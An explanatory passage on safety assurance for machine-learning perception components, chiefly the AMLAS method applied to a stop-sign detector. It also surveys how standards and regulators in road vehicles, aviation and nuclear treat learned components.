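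The step from the component requirements to the model requirement doesn't hold as written, because in a single score such as mean average precision, good results on false alarms and position can make up for missed signs. Consider a detector that finds the stop sign in 92% of frames, never raises a false alarm and draws every box perfectly. It scores 0.92, which meets the model requirement of 0.90, but it fails the component's requirement of 95%. Paterson and colleagues say that a team must justify the threshold by showing that the component's three requirements follow from it. No such justification is possible for 0.90, and the team would need a separate limit on missed signs. Their example is only meant to illustrate the method, and they list precise metrics for safety requirements among the open questions.

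The data requirements lead to practical compromises. The example's images come from Germany, so the team has to remove those with signs that don't exist in the UK. The team also adds synthetic images of heavy rain because there are too few real ones. The conditions have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations. Even 20 images of each combination would mean about 35,000 images of stop signs alone.

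For verification, people outside the development team test the finished model on data that its developers have never used. AMLAS calls for these data to be difficult, with extra images from the extremes and combinations of conditions that human drivers find hard. This is sensible, but a team that wants a miss rate for ordinary driving has to weight the results, as in the fog example above. The team can also use formal verification to prove that fog up to a certain density never changes the model's answer for any image in the set. The proof covers only simulated fog on those images and doesn't show how well they represent the road.

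Deployment can create a new version of the model, which is easy to overlook. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights less precisely, so the team has to repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware.

Researchers, including Hawkins, have applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, a wildfire alert system and a program that recommends treatment for sepsis. In the sepsis project, the hardest part was deciding what counts as unsafe and turning that into requirements, which clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to do together. These projects show that teams can use the method, but not that it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how effective it is. AMLAS is designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, not for large language models.

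A complete argument can still leave a good deal of doubt. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse the sources of uncertainty in such arguments. They conclude that autonomous AI systems don't yet reach the level of integrity that engineers can demonstrate for conventional safety-critical systems. They propose several extensions to current practice that, if combined, "may go some way to reducing" the gap.

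### What sector rules ask for

Older standards disagree about the value of statistical evidence for software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for systems with the strictest safety requirements, but also states that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. The aircraft software standard DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because its writers had no confidence in the available methods.

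For road vehicles, the main text on learned components is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for an AI system from the requirements that the vehicle's design places on it, set requirements for the data, and support the result with an assurance argument. Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS contributed to this guidance. The specification doesn't set a limit on how many pedestrians a detector may miss. The developer has to derive and justify that limit, so a faulty derivation like the one from 95% to 0.90 could pass unless a reviewer checks the arithmetic.

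In a March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European aviation regulator, EASA, asks applicants to trace the requirements on a learned component back to those of the larger system, define the conditions in which the component will operate, and provide quantifiable bounds on how well the model will perform on new data. Like the failure-free test, such bounds are normally valid only if the data resemble what the component will meet in use. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, its first regulatory proposal in this area.

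Nuclear regulators are at an earlier stage. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, considers how regulation could safely allow AI in nuclear operations and how to deal with the uncertainty AI brings. It is advice to the regulator and doesn't bind operators.
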